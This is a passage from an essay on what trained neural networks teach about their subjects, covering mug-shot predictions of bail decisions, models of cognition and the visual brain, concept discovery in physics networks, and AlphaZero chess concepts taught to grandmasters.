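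They also asked 15 people who work for a public defender's office and a legal aid society why judges jail defendants. Race was the only aspect of appearance that anyone mentioned. When shown pairs of mug shots, these practitioners predicted the decisions about as well as the network did. Their guesses and the network's predictions together explained almost exactly as much as the sum of what each explained alone, which suggests that the practitioners and the network relied on different information. A defence lawyer could therefore learn something new from the network. If a field experiment confirmed what she learned, she could explain the decisions in terms of judges and faces, without mentioning the network.

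### When the data are people's own words

Photographs do not record why anyone made a decision, but written notes may. Dell and Rambachan describe work by Baron and colleagues (2026) on child-protection investigators in Michigan, who decide whether to open a case against a family. The researchers trained a model to predict these decisions from the investigators' notes. They then selected notes with high and low predictions from families with similar recorded risks, and a language model named five themes that separated them, such as evidence of injury and confirmation that a child was well cared for. They measured how much of the predictable part the themes captured:

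completeness = (AUC of themes − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

The result was about 84 per cent. Applying the formula to the judges gives (0.601 − 0.5) / (0.625 − 0.5), or about 81 per cent. The 27 per cent for mug shots is not comparable with the 84 per cent, because it measures how well the named features reproduce the network's predictions.

In the Michigan study, the investigator who makes the decision also writes the notes, which could also explain a high score. Someone who has already decided to open a case may write more about a child's bruises than about a well-stocked kitchen. The themes might then describe how investigators justify decisions as well as how they reach them. The best investigators recorded evidence of adequate care 10.1 percentage points more often, but they may have looked harder for it or written more of it down. Dell and Rambachan suggest testing whether training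 weaker investigators to look for such evidence improves their decisions.

Putting a model's features into words can also lose information. Dell and Rambachan reanalysed 2,951 people's explanations of inflation, using a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features that predicted how much inflation each person expected. Adding a much longer set of hand-coded categories to basic facts about the respondents improved the predictions, and the 20 features captured 77 per cent of that improvement. When a language model named the features, the named concepts captured only 51 per cent. A name such as "government spending" is a person's or a program's best description of a feature, and the feature may respond to more than the name covers.

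### Centaur and the prediction of choices

Machine learning models also predict people's choices between lotteries and their moves in simple games better than economists' best theories do. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) are more ambitious and present a single model of human cognition. They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a large collection of psychology experiments.

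*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique, grants that Centaur predicts participants' choices remarkably well. Centaur also did well on the "cognitive decathlon", its makers' test of how well models predict human behaviour, and its internal representations seem to have become more aligned with that behaviour during training. The critique's concerns are theoretical. Binz and colleagues propose Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, and treat its success in reproducing behaviour as a sign that it shares something with the mechanisms of human thought.

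That inference is weak, because different mechanisms can produce the same choices, just as the Clock and the Pizza give the same sums. For example, people who return to a slot machine that has just paid out might be estimating each machine's value or following a simple habit, and a language model could predict their choices either way.

Testing a model outside the usual range of an experiment can expose differences between it and the people it predicts. For example, most people can repeat about seven random digits. A model that could repeat 200 would have a very different memory from a person's, even if it predicted people's choices between slot machines well.

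Psychologists can still use an accurate model to improve a theory that people can read. Some of a theory's errors are unavoidable because people are inconsistent, but if a network correctly predicts choices that the theory gets wrong, the theory must be missing a pattern. Psychologists can examine those choices, propose a new rule and test it on new participants. They then have a better account of how people choose, without having assumed that people think like the network.

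### Networks as models of the brain

Some neuroscientists propose networks as models of the brain. Much of this work concerns the ventral visual system, a series of brain areas that helps people and other primates recognise objects. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, cites Bashivan and colleagues (2019), who used a deep network to predict how visual neurons would respond to new images. The network predicted these responses much better than traditional models could.

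If a network and a brain recognise a face by the same steps, then someone who has worked out the steps in the network also knows how the brain does it. Understanding the model would then be part of understanding the phenomenon. This is a stronger connection than any between a weather network and the atmosphere, since nobody thinks that air recognises patterns in layers. But researchers have to show that the steps are the same, and predicting the activity of neurons is not enough. To make such a prediction, they usually fit a formula of this kind:

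firing rate ≈ b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Each a is the activity of one unit in the network, and the researchers choose b and the weights w to match recordings from the brain. With enough units, the formula may fit a neuron's recorded activity well even if no unit does the same job as that neuron. Colaço and colleagues point out that this mapping can be hard to understand even for someone who understands the network.

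They recommend that modellers specify which features of a network they attribute to the brain. Each such claim needs its own evidence. Nobody believes that a brain area has exactly as many neurons as a layer has units. A modeller might claim that the brain processes images in a similar series of stages, but not that it learns by the same procedure.

Sexton and Love (2022) tested the idea that successive layers of a network correspond to successive brain areas. They translated recordings of brain activity into activity in a network and checked whether the network could still categorise images. If the idea were right, activity from an early brain area should have worked best in an early layer. But even activity from early areas worked only in a high layer. This is good evidence against matching layers to areas one by one, though the brain and the network may still share other features.

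Another test is whether networks behave like people. People shown a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant tend to see a cat, while many networks classify it as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues (2022) argue that, because of differences like this, researchers cannot yet use such networks to learn how human vision works. Crook and Kästner draw a milder conclusion in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*. They would provisionally keep the features that networks and brains seem to share, such as units that specialise in particular shapes, and drop the reliance on texture. Researchers could then vary a network's design and training to find out which features matter.

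Comparing networks with and without a proposed mechanism gives better evidence for that mechanism than accurate prediction alone. Kozachkov and colleagues (2022) trained networks to remember items during a delay. Some had connections that changed briefly with use, as connections between neurons can. Both kinds of network coped well with distractions, but the performance of those with changeable connections declined more gradually when connections failed, and their activity was more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. These results don't rule out other mechanisms that would have the same effects.

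The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta doubts that accurate networks will bring much understanding of the brain. A simple formula from 1986 estimates arm movements from the activity of neurons. Its assumptions are false, but neuroscientists can easily see how it works. A network from 2012 is more accurate, but its equations, if written out, would have too many terms for anyone to sense what a change would do. Chirimuuta concludes that neuroscientists must trade accuracy for understanding.

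Crook and Kästner accept that accurate models may be harder to understand, but deny that people therefore learn less about the brain from them. In their example, five factors determine how a system behaves. Bob has a model with two factors, which he understands perfectly. Alice's model has all five, but she ignores one and makes mistakes with the others. Her predictions are still better than Bob's, so Crook and Kästner say she understands the system better.

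The example shows that a person can benefit from a model without fully understanding it. But Crook and Kästner stipulate that the quantities in Alice's model approximate the real factors. With a trained network, a neuroscientist has to find out whether this is true. Better predictions are also only one sign of understanding. Crook and Kästner acknowledge this elsewhere, adding the abilities to answer many kinds of questions and to intervene.

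One proposal is to train a network on a task that animals perform, compare its behaviour with theirs, analyse how the network works, and then form and test a hypothesis about the brain. Parts of this approach have worked. In the image network InceptionV1, researchers found that more than 50,000 parameters for detecting curves carried out a simple algorithm, and they rebuilt that part by hand. Willeke and colleagues (2023) later created images that strongly excited neurons in V4, a visual area of the brain, in macaque monkeys. Some groups of neurons responded most to eye-like shapes, and others to patterns like fur or grids. Units in InceptionV1 had strikingly similar responses, although nobody had designed that network as a model of the brain.

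Monkeys and networks might share preferences because both have to deal with eyes and fur, and they could reach those preferences by different steps. Willeke and colleagues suggest using networks to predict how V4 neurons respond to boundaries between colours, and checking the predictions in monkeys. Accurate predictions would support a claim about what the neurons respond to. Neuroscientists would also have to test the intermediate steps to show that the brain computes the response as the network does.

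### Reasons, institutions and reactions

Even a network that worked exactly like a judge's brain would leave out some of what people want to know about a judge. A judge can cite a defendant's long criminal record to defend a decision, but not the defendant's untidy beard. A network trained on decisions uses both as inputs to predict the outcome. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite studies in which judges' decisions varied with the weather, whether their football team had lost and whether the hearing fell on the defendant's birthday. No judge would offer these as reasons, and a judge may sincerely deny that they had any influence. Understanding a decision may require knowing both the reasons and the influences, and a network's predictions do not distinguish between them.

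Institutions also affect what gets into the data, much as hospital care did for pneumonia patients with asthma. This makes it hard to test whether judges are right to treat a defendant's appearance as a sign of risk. A researcher could check whether defendants with high predictions from their mug shots commit more crimes, but the records include only rearrests, and the police may react to the same faces. There is also no record of what jailed defendants would have done if released.

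Ludwig and Mullainathan estimated how large the missing effect would have to be. For risk alone to explain the judges' use of faces, a one-unit rise in the network's prediction would have to raise the chance of another arrest by 1.14 units on average. Among the 76.7 per cent of defendants whom judges released, the chance rose by only 0.61. If A is the unknown figure for the rest, then

0.767 × 0.61 + 0.233 × A = 1.14

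so A would have to be about 2.9, nearly five times the figure for released defendants. They consider this implausible and tentatively conclude that the judges were making a mistake. The calculation is useful because it replaces a vague worry about missing data with a definite question, but nobody can check the answer in these records.

People, unlike planets, may also react to a published finding. Defence lawyers who heard about the mug shots could make sure their clients shaved before a hearing. If grooming itself influences judges, judges would release more defendants. If judges respond to something that usually goes with grooming, shaving might not affect their decisions. In either case, a network trained on photographs from 2017 to 2020 could become less accurate, because a tidy appearance would no longer distinguish the same defendants.

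Judges could react too, by trying to ignore appearance. The claim that grooming influences judges might then be true when researchers publish it and false a few years later. A field experiment would face the same difficulty, since judges who knew its purpose might not decide as they normally do.

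## Must one understand the phenomenon to understand the model?

The researchers who studied altered mug shots already knew what a well-groomed person looks like, so they could say that the network responded to grooming. Someone without that idea could have measured the same changes in the network's output but would have had no word for what the faces had in common. This suggests that a person must know something about a phenomenon to understand a model of it. How much she must know depends on whether she is building the model, describing its computation mathematically, or saying what its parts stand for.

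### Building a network without knowing the subject

Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, argue that people can build an accurate model while knowing almost nothing about its subject. They call an activity theory-indifferent if people can carry it out without the theory of the field. "Theory" here covers the field's laws, models, vocabulary and background assumptions.

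They contrast trained networks with the SIR model, which epidemiologists use to study how a disease spreads:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

S is the number of people who can catch the disease, I the number infected, R the number who have recovered or died, and N the total population. β is the rate of infection and γ the rate at which infected people recover or die. No term moves anyone back into S, because the modeller assumes that people who have had the disease are immune. Epidemiologists use data mainly to estimate β and γ, and base the rest of the model on what they know about infection.

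An engineer can train a network without understanding the phenomenon it models. The procedure for reducing the error is the same whether the network predicts cancer risks or incomes. She chooses the type of network mainly by the format of the data. For pictures of cats or of moles, she might use a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. Termine and colleagues imagine an engineer whose network detects signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. When someone asks her for a network that detects arthritis, she retrains the old one on scans of knees and adjusts a few settings if it isn't accurate enough. Even the choice of features is becoming automatic. Psychiatric researchers used to select quantities such as the thickness of the brain's cortex, but newer networks learn features from the pixels.

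This is convincing about the engineer, but someone had to decide which knees in the training set had arthritis. Termine and colleagues accept that a field's theory gets into a model through the data, which they call theory-infection. They treat preparing the data as a separate job because specialists usually finish it before the engineer starts. But if labelling the knees is part of building the model, the project needs a radiologist.

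Termine and colleagues also measure success by accuracy on new cases from the same source as the training data. A network that relies on recognising which hospital took a scan can pass that test, and the engineer may not know enough about hospitals to suspect this. AlphaFold also poses a difficulty for their view, because its designers relied heavily on knowledge of proteins. They reply that such knowledge is helpful but unnecessary for building accurate models in general. But the knee scans do not show that anyone could have matched AlphaFold without such knowledge.

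Using a model, as opposed to understanding it, can require knowledge of the phenomenon. In an earlier draft, Termine and colleagues introduce the term theory-aid for cases in which scientists rely on the theory of their field to interpret a model and decide what to do with it. The engineer can report that a knee has a score of 0.8, but a doctor has to know about arthritis to decide what that means for the patient.

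### What the parts stand for

Describing the computation takes no more knowledge of the subject than building the network does. Anyone with the weights can write down the learned function, and anyone who can run the network can set a unit to zero and see how the output changes. The engineer might find that unit 12 raises the score whenever units 3 and 7 are both active. To find that unit 12 responds to worn cartilage, she would have to know what worn cartilage looks like. The general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

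1. To say what a feature inside a model stands for, a person has to describe it in terms of the phenomenon.
2. She gets those terms from what she already knows about the phenomenon.
3. This part of understanding a model therefore depends on some understanding of the phenomenon.

*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge 2024) discusses at length two studies by Bau and colleagues that support both premises. In 2017, Bau and colleagues took images in which people had labelled the objects pixel by pixel, and looked for units in image networks whose activity overlapped with a label. Some units matched "house" or "dog". The method could find only concepts that people had already labelled.

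In 2018 they examined a network that generates pictures. When they switched off units associated with trees, trees disappeared from the pictures. Other units produced faults, such as greyish-violet smudges, and switching off those units improved the pictures.

A critic of the first premise could describe all these units by the pixels they change, without mentioning trees. That description would be enough to predict the pictures, but it would not distinguish the tree units from the smudge units, since both change pixels. Somebody has to know what belongs in a scene to call one a tree and the other a fault, so auditing a model can require knowledge of the phenomenon too.

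For formally defined tasks, mathematics alone can be enough to understand the model, provided the researcher knows more of it than the task's definition requires. Researchers who took apart the modular addition networks needed trigonometry but no observations of the world. That trigonometry was still knowledge of the phenomenon, because modular addition is itself mathematical and the terms that describe the networks' computation also describe modular addition. A child who can add hours on a clock but has never heard of a cosine would not recognise the circle in the weights.

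The second premise is more doubtful, because a person might learn a new concept from the model. Boge describes SciNet, a network that Iten and colleagues trained in 2020 to predict a pendulum's position. It compresses a record of past positions into three numbers and calculates later positions from them. After training, one number varied with the pendulum's damping constant b, another varied with its spring constant k, and the third barely changed. Boge points out that these numbers were easy to interpret only because the researchers already knew which quantities to plot them against.

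The task did not require such a convenient result. A network that stored b + k and b − k could have predicted equally well, because adding the two gives 2b and subtracting them gives 2k. Even a physicist would have found its numbers harder to recognise.

Suppose a researcher who had never heard of damping saw SciNet's numbers. She could swing the same pendulum in air, in water and in oil, and notice that one number rose each time. She would then have begun to acquire the concept of damping with the network's help, so not all the terms need come from what she already knew. But she would have done so by learning about pendulums, and she would have needed some idea of thick and thin fluids to think of the experiment.

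### Features that nobody has a name for

Boge calls the tree units and SciNet's numbers functional concept proxies. Something in a network is a functional concept proxy for a set of tasks if it plays the same causal role in all of them as a concept would in a person's thinking, but fails to in at least one task outside the set. Boge does not call them concepts, because they lack the connections that concepts have. A person who knows what a bed is would not come to regard smudges as a normal part of bedrooms. In another case, researchers altered a picture of a panda by adding noise too faint for people to notice. A network that had recognised the panda then classified the picture as a gibbon, with more confidence than before.

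His best evidence that such proxies account for a network's success comes from particle physics. In 2018 Chang and colleagues trained a network to pick out simulated collisions that had produced a hypothetical particle. The network received only basic measurements. A physicist would use them to calculate the mass of the particle that had decayed, and Chang and colleagues wanted to know whether the network relied on the same information. They gave each collision the weight

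w = 1/n

where n is the number of collisions with about the same mass. If 80 collisions have one mass and 20 have another, the weights in each group add up to 1, so neither mass is more common than the other. In one version of the physics, this reduced the network to guessing. In another, it still did somewhat better than guessing until they also removed information about the angles at which the particles flew apart.

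The network had therefore learned something equivalent to mass. Boge worries that a network could do the same with a feature that physicists have never thought of. He calls this the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to subtle cues from its trainer. Researchers call a network a Clever Hans when it succeeds through an artefact. An Actually Smart Hans succeeds by tracking a real feature that is present throughout the data and useful for prediction, but that people have no concept of. Scientists would then be unable to say why the network succeeds or to build their own theory around the feature.

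Boge's cases show only that this could happen. In all of them, researchers recognised the feature because they already had the concept. But they would get the same results even if unnamed features were common, since comparing features with known concepts cannot reveal an unknown one. The physics experiment suggests a better way to look for such features. If a network still does better than guessing after researchers have removed every quantity they can think of, something else in the data must be helping it.

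Chess networks give a weaker hint. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy. The deeper layers, which are responsible for its superior play, encoded them with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people lack. They may also have discarded information no longer needed to choose a move, or hold it in a form that the researchers' methods could not read.

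### Telling a real feature from an artefact

A Clever Hans and an Actually Smart Hans can look the same to the people who use them, because each predicts well and nobody can say what feature it responds to. They differ in why that feature accompanies the right answer. If the feature is an artefact, it does so because of how people produced the data. For example, physicists who simulate an undiscovered particle have to assume a mass for it. A network trained on the simulation may learn to use that mass to identify the particle, and could miss the particle if its real mass is different.

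The most informative tests change either the phenomenon or the way people record it, and keep the other the same. A dermatologist could photograph the same moles with another camera, in different lighting and without a ruler beside them. If the melanoma classifier's predictions changed, it would be relying on something about how the photographs were taken. She could also photograph developing moles over several years, in the same way each time, and check whether the predictions followed the disease.

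Testing the network at a new hospital is less conclusive, because the patients and the methods both change. A real feature may be less useful among the new patients, while an artefact such as a chest drain may still be predictive because doctors at both hospitals use drains to treat collapsed lungs.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue that networks are vulnerable to tiny changes to an image, such as the noise added to the panda, because they respond to fragile features that nonetheless hold across a great deal of data. Boge cites this work to argue that a feature need not be an artefact just because such changes can destroy it.

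The dermatologist could run all these tests without having a name for the feature. She would still need to know about moles and photography, because she has to decide which changes should make no difference.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find chess concepts in AlphaZero's network that are absent from human games, and to teach them to people. The program learned chess by playing against itself. It combines the network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already reported that many human chess concepts could be recovered from the network, although the network had never seen a human game.

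They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late in training. For each one, they compared the network's activity along the continuation AlphaZero chose, z⁺, with its activity along a worse continuation, z⁻. They then looked for a list of numbers v, with as many zeros as possible, that gives the chosen continuation a higher score at every step t:

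v · z⁺(t) > v · z⁻(t)

If the activity at one step is (3, 1, 2) on the chosen line and (1, 1, 2) on the worse one, then v = (1, 0, 0) selects the only entry that differs and gives scores of 3 and 1. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

Each v is a candidate concept, and most candidates were useless or familiar. Schut and colleagues used two filters. The first was a teaching test. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then tried to rebuild each remaining v from patterns in the network's activity during human games, and again from patterns in AlphaZero's own games:

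novelty = error with human games − error with AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every number of patterns they used, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 would pass both tests.

The novelty score compares games, not what players know. A grandmaster may fully understand an idea but rarely have the chance or the courage to play it.

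Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and afterwards solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

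| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so White can give up the queen, which players value at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. Without the pawn move, White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

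Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and the results don't support a stronger claim. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. All four studied AlphaZero's concepts, so the study didn't compare them with grandmasters who spent the same time on unrelated AlphaZero positions. The four may have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely because grandmasters already look for unusual ideas all the time. They did make this comparison with programs, and the programs trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than those trained on the concepts.

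It is unclear whether the grandmasters acquired concepts they had no words for. Schut and colleagues admit that it is hard to see what the puzzles for one concept have in common, and note that any description in words will make a new concept resemble old ones. One grandmaster explained a surprising queen move in ordinary terms, as protecting one square and keeping an enemy knight off another. The novelty lay in combining familiar ideas in positions where players would not expect them to work.

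This answers part of the argument from interpretation, because a person can learn to use a feature of a model before anyone has described it. But Schut and colleagues chose the strongest players they could find because they suspected that only people at the limits of human knowledge could learn these concepts. If they were right, even learning without words depends on already understanding the game very well.

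Telling real features from artefacts is also much easier in chess. The rules are complete, the data carry no traces of cameras or hospitals, and anyone who doubts a move can play on and see who wins. That makes AlphaZero's move a reasonable standard for the right answer. In medicine, agreement with the network would be a poor standard, because people can learn its mistakes as easily as its insights. A radiologist who studied enough predictions from a faulty COVID-19 network might come to agree with it more often by learning to look at the letter in the corner of the X-ray.

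Ludwig and Mullainathan's work on judges is a close parallel in an empirical science. Their participants also learned from unlabelled examples, but the researchers had to check what the participants had learned against judges' actual decisions.
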